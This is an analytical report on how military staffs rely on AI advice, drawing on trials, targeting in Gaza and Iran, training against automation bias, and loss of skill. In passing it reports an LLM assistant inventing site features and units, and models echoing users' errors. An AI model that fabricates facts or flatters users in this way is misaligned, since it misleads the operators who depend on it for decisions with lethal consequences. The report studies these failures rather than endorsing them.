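In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reported for the Air Force on a later experiment in which the tools produced whole courses of action in under a minute. Raters judged 97% of the best tool's options viable, whereas human crews typically took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. This compares the best tool with the typical crew. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the winning vendor had cleaned and reorganised the data beforehand, and the time reported for the tools excludes this work. One initially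 sceptical operator came to trust the tools more after seeing that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". The Air Force held another experiment in May 2026, and Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, quotes its director saying that early trends again show faster decisions. These results measure the software's speed and the quality of its options, but not how often hurried operators accepted bad ones.

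### Ten people guarding a site

CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence laboratory, tested a language model on a timed task. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. The ten participants worked for CAE's British defence business and had no military experience. Each had to protect a simulated waterside industrial site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. When a threat appeared on the map, the participant sent a unit to identify it, for example as an intruder or a lost civilian, and then had to send the right unit to deal with it.

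The assistant consisted of three OpenAI models. At the start, o1 wrote a plan for the whole scenario. The faster o1-mini used that plan to suggest a next step whenever the situation changed, usually within ten seconds. GPT-4o answered typed questions. Each participant did the task four times, with and without the assistant at each of two workloads. The lighter workload was five threats in ten minutes, one after another, and the heavier was fourteen that could overlap. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one condition.

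| | 5 threats, no assistant | 5 threats, assistant | 14 threats, no assistant | 14 threats, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |
| Time looking at the assistant | | 109 seconds | | 92 seconds |
| Trust in the assistant (0 to 100) | | 70 | | 52.5 |

With fourteen threats, participants investigated about 11.7 without the assistant and 9.4 with it, but resolved just under six either way. Eye tracking showed that they spent about 20% of their time looking at the assistant and roughly a quarter less time watching the simulation, so they may have missed new threats on the map while reading. The assistant also made them feel more rushed. With only five threats, it raised their average rating of time pressure from 31 to 53 out of 100.

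When participants were busy, they looked at the model for about as long as they did otherwise, asked it no more questions and trusted it less. This counts against the idea that time pressure makes people use the model more. That idea assumes that taking advice saves time, but here the advice was one more thing to read, and people who could see the map and click on a unit didn't need it.

The drop in trust from 70 to 52.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Its p-value is 0.029, but Price and colleagues compared four scores from the same questionnaire. The correction they applied to their performance results would raise the p-value to about 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in investigated threats remains significant after that correction.

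Lower trust may also have been correct. The assistant did not have the units' locations, so it couldn't identify the closest one, and that probably matters more with fourteen threats than with five. It also made things up, such as an entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water, and extra armed units. The researchers logged the questions people typed but did not report how often people followed the suggested step, so the data can't rule out that busier participants trusted the assistant less but followed its suggestions more often.

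The study had only ten participants, and they were new to the simulation and to this kind of work. An experienced watch officer would have had attention to spare. The display was a plain text window beside the map, and Price and colleagues concede that its long sentences, crude design and poor connection to the simulation probably added to the distraction. The task was also simple enough that people may not have needed advice. On the other hand, the first model had received a list of the coming threats at the start, which no real staff would get, and the assistant still did not improve results.

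The models are from 2024, and current ones would make fewer mistakes. A better model alone would not remove the distraction, because people would still have to look away from the map to read the text. Showing the suggestion on the map, for example as an arrow from the patrol boat to the threat, might remove it. People could then follow the suggestion faster, but it would also be easier to follow without thinking.

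Time pressure probably pushes people towards whatever finishes the job soonest. That would explain why they neglect advice they must read on top of their work, and would suggest that they accept advice that does the work for them. A guard at a screen can act without the advice in one click, but a staff that rejects a model's annex has to write its own. The West Point cadets mostly kept their own answers under a time limit, which is consistent with people neglecting advice that adds to their work. No experiment with officers has tested whether time pressure makes them accept advice that does the work for them.

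### Mission analysis in two hours

The trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which compared 14 students with a pair using AI agents, comes closer to staff work. According to Small Wars Journal, the 14 students took about five hours to do their mission analysis, or about 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or four person-hours, with one hour spent setting up the agents and one generating the products.

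The article gives the larger group's total as five hours, but its 4.5 hours for analysis, half an hour for slides and half an hour for rehearsals add up to 5.5. Perhaps the total leaves out the rehearsals, since the pair's two hours include none either. Those two hours also include no time for checking, although the article says people must validate what the agents produce. But a staff that had already built its agents might need only the second hour.

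Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, who wrote the article, scored the AI briefing themselves. They rated it 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence section scored 30% because the agents could describe a map but not draw one. Since 100% means an exact match, the scale measures resemblance, and a clearer mission statement than the students' would strictly count as a departure. With one group on each side and no independent raters, the trial shows that two people can produce a mission analysis quickly, but it shows much less about how good the analysis is.

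How a staff uses the three saved hours matters more for reliance than the saving itself. Weist and Kepley expect staffs to use them for more drafts, deeper analysis and rest. Three hours would also allow 36 five-minute checks, which might cover most of the figures that matter in the brigade's order. The 101st Airborne's 3rd Brigade reports using its saved time for war-gaming, which is another way to find errors.

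Others may claim the time a model saves before the staff can use it. The colonel could send the order out early, which is a good use of the time because the battalions would have longer to prepare. The division could also notice that its brigades now plan in 10 hours instead of 16, and allow only 10 hours for the next order. The staff would then be as rushed as before, and more of the pages would be ones that none of them had written. Once every brigade has the same tools, it is hard for one colonel to ask for more time than the others need.

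An army can also use the savings from AI to cut staff. Richards and Arrington argue that AI makes smaller headquarters possible, which can disperse more easily and are harder for an enemy to detect. They would cut the part of the staff that produces information and mostly keep the part that coordinates it and answers for it, and they want the Pentagon to try this in one headquarters first. They also warn that a staff with too little redundancy may not survive losing a section chief in a crisis. Staff cuts can also prevent checking. If a headquarters cuts the engineers who would have worked out the ford's load limit because a model now produces it, nobody is left who can check the figure, and the staff will rely on the model even when they have plenty of time.

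### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The claim that Lavender's operators approved targets in about 20 seconds comes from one unnamed source in +972 Magazine's 2024 investigation, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted. The source described spending that long on each person on the system's list before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male, and called the staff a "rubber stamp". Other intelligence officers also described checks lasting seconds, but Fortune (2024) could not verify any of the accounts.

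The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and says that analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Washington Times (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that such tools are used early in the process and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later study the recommendations in a "target room". Both accounts would be partly true if a careful review followed a quick first look, but the source was describing the last check before a bombing. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders can't settle the facts without access to the systems, but judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

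If the reports are right, the pace of the war may not have required checks as short as 20 seconds. Lavender's list reportedly held up to 37,000 names. Twenty analysts working 12 hours a day could have spent 20 seconds on each name in less than a day, or ten minutes on each in 26 days. If a proper check took four hours, they would have needed about 20 months. In that case, the Israeli intelligence officer who said that human review of every target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation reported, would have been right. But an army in that position can also decide to attack fewer of the people on the list.

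The officers explained the seconds-long checks by saying that the list was long and most of the people on it were unimportant. Under the checking rule, a target's unimportance is a reason to check more, because little is lost by waiting a day to attack a junior militant, while the harm from bombing the wrong person's home is just as great. Such short checks make sense under the rule only if the headquarters gives that harm very little weight. The rule doesn't determine that weight, so commanders have to choose it.

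### Strikes on Iran

The pace of the American campaign in 2026 is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, swore in a court declaration that AI had helped strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reported. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate by the think tank CSIS that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

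A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. A hundred teams working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each one, and planners could have reviewed many targets before the war began. Tech Brew reported that AI had apparently cut the staff needed for this work in Iran from 2,000 people to about 20, which would leave little time per target. But CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces those numbers to an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how many people reviewed targets in Iran.

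*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but gives no figure. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Maven's classified use rose 89% in a month and that its language models at one point processed about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in a day. These figures measure how much the models were used, not whether anyone questioned the output.

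The language model's contribution to the tempo is also uncertain. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank the first day's roughly 1,000 targets. CSIS cites an unnamed official who credits language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images. Neither figure measures the quality of the targets.

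How quickly the campaign needed to strike depended on the target. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones among the 13,000. An air-defence battery can shoot at aircraft, and a mobile one can drive away, so delay is risky. A factory will still be there next week, so another day of checking does little harm. According to O'Connor, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, which suggests the campaign had time to spare for many of them. But more time doesn't help if the reviewer only rechecks outdated intelligence, which press reports blame, along with over-reliance on AI, for the strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day.

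Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one will check the answer afterwards. The checking rule requires an estimate of the chance of error, and a headquarters that never reviews its past strikes or orders has to guess it. Reviewing a strike after it is over doesn't delay it. Adopting new models quickly makes the guess worse. Kane and Chaudhry point out that Pentagon strategy now calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out where each one fails. They expect operators to learn to distrust such models and work around them.

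## Can training teach officers when to rely on the model?

Training can probably teach officers to follow wrong advice less often. But most methods that researchers have tested on users of language models either have inconsistent effects or also make people reject more good advice. Several military schools teach AI, but no armed force appears to have published a controlled test of whether a course changes what officers do with a model's advice.

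### What a course has to teach

A course has to teach officers which tasks a particular model tends to get wrong, and how much to check its advice depending on the risk. Officers also need the habit of forming their own opinion before they read the model's answer.

Courses in writing prompts teach people to get better answers from a model. Better answers contain fewer errors to catch, but a captain can write excellent prompts and still never check the replies. DefenseScoop reported that the Army's doctrine directorate is training its writers to "apply approved AI tools to their work immediately". That phrase describes training in how to use the tools, which is a different skill from judging what they produce.

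In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked options in survival problems, first alone and then with a language model. They did this before and after training in prompting, which for some of them focused on models' tendency to agree with the user. The training improved the model's advice, which repeated people's mistakes less often. But mistakes from the conversation still got into the advice, and the study concludes that prompting skill and AI literacy may not be enough.

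A workshop for students had a more encouraging result in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). After accepting a vague prompt in a science task, students who had attended asked the model follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had not. Those who attended also seemed better at judging whether the model's answers were correct, mainly when the prompt was clear.

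### A little knowledge may raise reliance

Horowitz and Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and found that people's reliance on AI did not improve steadily with their background in AI. Participants did the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later repeated. Their background in AI was scored from 0 to 1, combining knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (whether they had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after seeing the AI's advice.

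| Measure of background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Novices are wary of the machine, people with some background trust it too readily, and well-informed people know its limits. A two-hour demonstration mostly adds familiarity, and reliance rose more with familiarity than with any other measure. A short course could therefore make officers more willing to accept a model's draft.

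That is a reasonable worry, but the study can't confirm it, because nobody took a course and the curve compares different people. The curve also shows only how ready people were to follow advice, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. In a separate analysis of people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

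The fall at the right-hand end is also less certain than the table suggests. For the combined score *b*, the fitted curve is

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

The curve peaks at a score of 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and at least three-quarters of the participants scored below that. The 16% is the curve's value at a score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. At that score the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages peak much earlier, at around 0.2. So reliance probably rises and then falls, but the data don't show how much an officer would have to learn to get past the peak.

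Courses that stress the limits of AI may lower trust in all of its output. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people played the part of a model being trained. Participants reported higher AI literacy than a comparison group (55.2 against 51.4), but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because the comparison material also discussed AI's limitations. Neither measure shows whether anyone became better at telling good advice from bad.

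### Practising on a model that fails

Feedback has worked best so far. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people stopped following a model that was always wrong only when they learned the right answers. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also learned after each practice picture whether they had been right. Those who got every practice picture right later changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The best performers also changed their answers more often for an extensively tested AI (20%) than for one still in testing (16%), while the weakest did not distinguish between the two. Officers who know how good they are at a task may be better able to weigh advice about it, but this comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of skill.

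Practice with a model that always works may do harm. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Officers may get a similar start from a vendor's demonstration, which usually goes well. But all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much that contributed to their errors.

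Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist at Fort Leavenworth, wants units to train with AI that is wrong, degraded or missing, just as they practise with map and compass in case GPS fails. In Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*, he also asks the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres that vary stress, fatigue and tempo. He thinks the Army can't assume that civilian findings will carry over to the battlefield and has to produce its own evidence.

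The closest study to test trained professionals with planted errors comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors.

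Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Even after 20 hours of sensible instruction, doctors were still vulnerable to flawed recommendations in their own field. The course may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

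Training may still help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI-literacy training. A course could plausibly improve an officer's results when the model is right and help much less when it is wrong.

Some habits of careful users look teachable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked on a quiz, a summary and a travel plan with a model that inserted plausible falsehoods. Those who resisted the falsehoods first made sure they understood the task and then looked up specific details. Those who didn't tended to paste in whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted a falsehood even after hesitating over it. However, careful people may have these habits because they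 are careful, and nobody knows whether the habits would work as well for others.

### Forcing people to stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as giving their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research showing that withholding advice or asking for a judgement first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. It also cites a case in which three such methods did not reduce bias among 373 participants judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The methods were least effective for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

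In the experiment closest to staff work, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed drafts that an AI system had written, along with its plan for each. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no mental load. Doing both exercises was no better than identifying assumptions alone and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" exercise more helpful, so a staff college that chose its exercises from student feedback might drop the more effective one.

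These steps can have drawbacks, which Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured in *To Rely or Not to Rely* with 400 American online participants. Each answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice appeared unchanged, with a reminder to verify it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or as reasoning without the final answer. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

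| Advice came with | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Reasoning only | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, every change to the plain advice made people follow bad advice less often. Highlighting and withholding the answer also seemed to make them follow good advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. On the jars, withholding the answer clearly made people follow good advice less often, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first attempt. Following good advice less often does more harm as models improve. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone. If they kept responding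 in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 72% right with plain advice, 68% with only the reasoning and 65% with highlighting.

The one-sentence reminder would give about 75%, and it was the only addition that clearly improved people's choices, though only on the logic questions. Each person saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect people would learn to ignore it. According to its title, one randomised trial of the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes found that such warnings fail.

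Checklists are common in the military, but there is little evidence on whether they help officers decide when to rely on a model, and some of it is discouraging. Hay recounts NASA experiments in which flight crews used either a paper checklist or an electronic one with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often and talked to each other less. A checklist that the model fills in could have the same effect on a staff. A printed card on which a major must write the plan's three weakest assumptions would be closer to what Ghosh and colleagues tested.

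### Telling officers where the model fails

Training could cover a model's accuracy figures, but people find them hard to use. Slides from the Origen Workshop report that helping people interpret an AI system's stated accuracy did not improve their reliance on it. Showing people how certain the system was about each case helped somewhat, but less when they and the system were unsure about the same cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave instead of benchmark scores, which mean little to most users. For example, a staff might read that the model is good at finding tasks in an order and bad at working out march times.

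The 101st Airborne's 3rd Brigade compiled something like this list from experience. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it spent a year building AI into its planning and gave each staff section its own bots, and its commander said that "we found areas we did not want to use it". The brigade learned this on its own kind of work, which no general course could offer. But such a list has to be retested whenever the model changes.

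Michael Perry, an Air Force officer, proposes a more formal method in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Commanders would judge a language model much as they judge "junior lieutenants", by character (its ethics, fairness and safety), competence (truthfulness, robustness and privacy) and control (transparency and accountability). He gives each published test a weight for military use, from 0.8 for privacy to 1.5 for factual knowledge. The weights are close enough that they may not change the ranking of models much. For example, resisting hallucination, at 1.4, counts only 1.4 times as much as avoiding toxic language. The two measures for control are still proposals, and nobody can yet score models on them.

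The framework could help a headquarters choose a model, but it isn't a course and wouldn't help a captain decide which paragraph to check. Perry himself says that trust depends on context. He trusts his dog not to take food from the table, but only while he is in the room. The comparison with lieutenants has a similar limit, because a commander watches the same lieutenant for months, while a headquarters may change models after a few weeks.

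### What the services teach

West Point has the most extensive stated program. According to Kahn and colleagues, all cadets learn the fundamentals of AI and how to work with it responsibly, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. The stated goal is justified confidence, meaning that a cadet's expectations of a system should match its real accuracy. This is essentially calibrated reliance, which is the right goal for such training.

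*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which the college's student staff groups met to review and validate an AI system's account of how the enemy would react. This comes closer to teaching officers when to rely on the model than a lesson in prompting does, especially if an instructor knows where the errors are. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the college's faculty have also used a language model to play the higher headquarters in a final exercise. That gives students a busier and more responsive headquarters to work for, but students who spend days carrying out the model's instructions may get little practice in doubting them.

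Commanders also value training without AI. In DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Colonel Bell of the 101st said soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it". Officers who can plan a crossing themselves are also better at spotting flaws in a model's plan.

In the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, governments also made a political commitment to train personnel who "use or approve the use of" such systems to understand their capabilities and limits, judge their use in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This covers commanders who approve a system's use as well as the staff officers who operate it, and commanders are probably harder to get into a classroom. But the provision addresses only over-reliance, so a state could meet it with a course that taught officers to reject all of a model's advice.

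### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues only suggest that training protected the cadets. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the effect of training as a finding in its headline and describes the errors as trusting a mistaken chatbot, but the study involved no training or chatbot. In the same article, Horowitz says more cautiously that the result suggests such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' preparation is probably not typical of the military.

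All 236 cadets attended the same academy, so the study can't compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Only 45% of those invited finished the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and they may have been the more diligent ones. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also fits the training explanation badly. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks, so they should have been among the readiest to change their answers, but they did so about half as often as the civilians. The two scores weight their components differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something other than general knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Skill at recognising aircraft and a habit of checking are likelier causes, and West Point may or may not have taught them that habit.

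A staff college could test the effect of training by randomly assigning its staff groups to courses. Some groups would take a course in prompting, some would take an equally long course in when to rely on a model, and the rest would take a course later. In the reliance course, officers would answer each planning question before seeing the model's advice, then learn whether their answer or the model's was right. The model would make most of its errors on a few kinds of task, and the officers would have to work out which kinds.

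The researchers would test the officers a month or more later, during an ordinary exercise, using a different model that failed on different tasks. Officers who had only memorised the first model's faults would do no better than the others. The researchers would record how much wrong advice each group followed, how much right advice it rejected, and whether it focused its checks on the tasks where the new model was weakest.

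The trial would have to be large, because the harm from training (rejecting more right advice) is harder to detect than the benefit (following less wrong advice). Suppose officers disagree with the model 100 times and the model is right in 80 of those cases. If the course cuts the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 25%, they make three fewer mistakes. If it also raises the share of right advice they reject from 20% to 25%, they make four more. Overall, they do slightly worse, unless following wrong advice does more damage than rejecting right advice. Detecting the benefit with the usual 80% chance takes about 150 independent cases of wrong advice in each group, while detecting the harm takes about 1,100 cases of right advice. A small trial could easily detect the benefit and miss the harm, even if the course left the officers worse off overall.

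## Do staff officers lose planning skills?

Staff officers who hand their analysis to a language model will probably get worse at doing it themselves, but no one has tested officers for this. The evidence comes from pilots, doctors, students and programmers. Much of it shows only that people make less effort around the time a machine helps them, not that they lose skill lastingly.

Relying on language models could weaken a staff's planning in three ways. Officers can lose a skill they once had, as when a major who used to plan river crossings can no longer do it unaided. Junior officers can fail to learn the skill because a model has always written their drafts. And a staff of capable planners can lack a shared understanding of a plan because they didn't work it out together. Refresher training might restore a lost skill, but officers who never learned to plan would need to be taught from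 the start. Even excellent planners won't know why their brigade chose a particular ford if nobody in the headquarters debated the choice.

### What a staff learns by arguing

Officers who work out a plan together learn things that aren't in the written order. In the brigade at the river, the logistics officer might learn that the artillery needs the only good road until midnight. The engineer might learn that the colonel would accept losing the ford but not an hour's delay.

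This knowledge matters most when the plan has to change. Suppose the river rises four hours before the crossing. By the one-third rule, the staff has 80 minutes to produce a new order. Reading a 60-page order at two minutes a page takes two hours, so officers who don't already know the reasoning can't learn it from the order in time.

A model could summarise the reasoning in a minute, provided that someone recorded it and the model still works. Three captains from the 101st Airborne warn in their Modern War Institute article that their AI tools ran in a connected, unclassified training environment. Commercial cloud models need a connection that an enemy will try to break, and the captains compare depending on them to depending on water or fuel. A staff can also lose a tool without enemy action. Washington Technology reported that planners in the Middle East were still using Anthropic's products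 while the Pentagon was working to replace them.

No experiment has measured this loss of skill in a staff. Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, who favour using AI in planning, acknowledge in Small Wars Journal that a model's tidy text may hide trade-offs that a human staff would bring out "through friction and debate". In their mission-analysis trial, two students did the work of 14. If a real staff worked that way, 12 officers would know the analysis only from the briefing. The trial compared the groups' products but did not test what each group understood.

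### Pilots and endoscopists

Airline pilots have let computers do part of their work for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read instruments and steer by hand, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

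The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all of them could still operate the older navigation equipment. They made mistakes because they didn't check the chart, work out where they were or decide what came next. Those tasks are much closer to staff planning than steering is.

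Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't show how good the pilots had been before. But all 16 said they had trained considerably in the older navigation, and none still practised it. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study that tested pilots when they were proficient and again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills lasted, but their thinking skills faded. That study involved no automation, so it shows only the effect of not practising.

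Medical researchers have tested doctors before and after the introduction of AI, though the AI was software that marks suspicious growths on a screen, not a language model. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

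The later patients were slightly younger, but the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and notes that seasonal variation might explain part of this drop. The endoscopists were also still using AI on other days. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, a change in attention that might disappear if the software were removed.

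*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced ones went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in the Polish study may have been temporary.

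The trial is only moderately reassuring. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Endoscopists still examine every patient themselves when the software is on, whereas an officer whose model drafts the estimate may do no analysis.

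### Learning with a model's help

Several experiments on learning bear on whether junior officers would acquire the skill. They gave people AI help at random and then tested them without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which some of about 1,000 high-school students had unrestricted use of GPT-4 while practising maths. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), online participants solved fractions with GPT-5 available. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles in which people could give up a fraction of a point for a correct hint from a simulated AI.

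| Who and what | Unaided measure | Had AI help earlier | Never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 students, maths | Exam score | 17% lower | |
| 52 programmers, new library | Quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| 585 online adults, fractions | Problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| 85 online adults, logic puzzles | Gain in correct placements per minute | 1.32 | 1.95 |

The people who had help did worse in every row, but the evidence in the last row is weak because the gap is significant only under a lenient test. In the puzzle study, even the people whose hints were easy to get improved, and they ended up as accurate as the others but slower.

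The fractions result may have little to do with skill. Participants used the model for 10 to 15 minutes, lost access to it without warning and took the test straight away. They were not paid for right answers. Adults don't forget fractions that quickly, so many of them had probably become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barcaui that found a lasting drop among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, which is closer to what an army needs to know.

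How people used the help seems to matter a great deal. In the fractions experiment, those who said they mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the later problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the model. But people chose how to use the model, so those who asked for answers may just have been less motivated. In the puzzle study, time spent working alone predicted improvement, while the number of hints requested did not. Training with AI may also improve people's later work without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study compared only six people.

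The evidence on writing, which takes up much of a junior staff officer's day, is thinner. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work suggests that help from a language model may make writers less engaged and their later unaided writing worse. Hoffman cites a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon in which chatbots seemed to reduce critical thinking, but the study relied on workers' reports of their own effort. He also mentions a limited MIT study and calls the research inconclusive.

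### Where the saved time goes

Hoffman's concern about "flabby thinking" applies mainly to officers who haven't joined yet. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's transformation command, has a similar worry about anyone who uses AI heavily. In a Defense One interview reported by Washington Technology, he said such people will use their brains "in a different way" and must still be able to criticise what they see. Canter, who wants to automate much of the Pentagon's staff work, also warns that too much automation would weaken the workforce's critical thinking.

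Weist and Kepley call these concerns legitimate in principle. But they argue in Small Wars Journal that using a model to draft and summarise frees officers to frame the problem, picture the battlefield and make ethical judgements, so good use of it can sharpen their skills.

The strongest case for this comes from a war game at the Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). A friendly battalion of three companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The model predicted that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength while the enemy fell to 40%, which the staff thought far too optimistic. When they asked why, its explanation was the full air and artillery support in the plan. The officers realised they had been assuming, without discussing it, that this support would have little effect. When they reran the turn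 with weak support, the battalion kept 55% of its strength.

The reruns showed that the model responded sensibly to its inputs, but not that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength. Still, the officers found an assumption they hadn't known they were making, which is the sort of thinking Weist and Kepley have in mind. They found it because their planning experience made the 75% figure look wrong. An officer without that experience might have accepted the figure.

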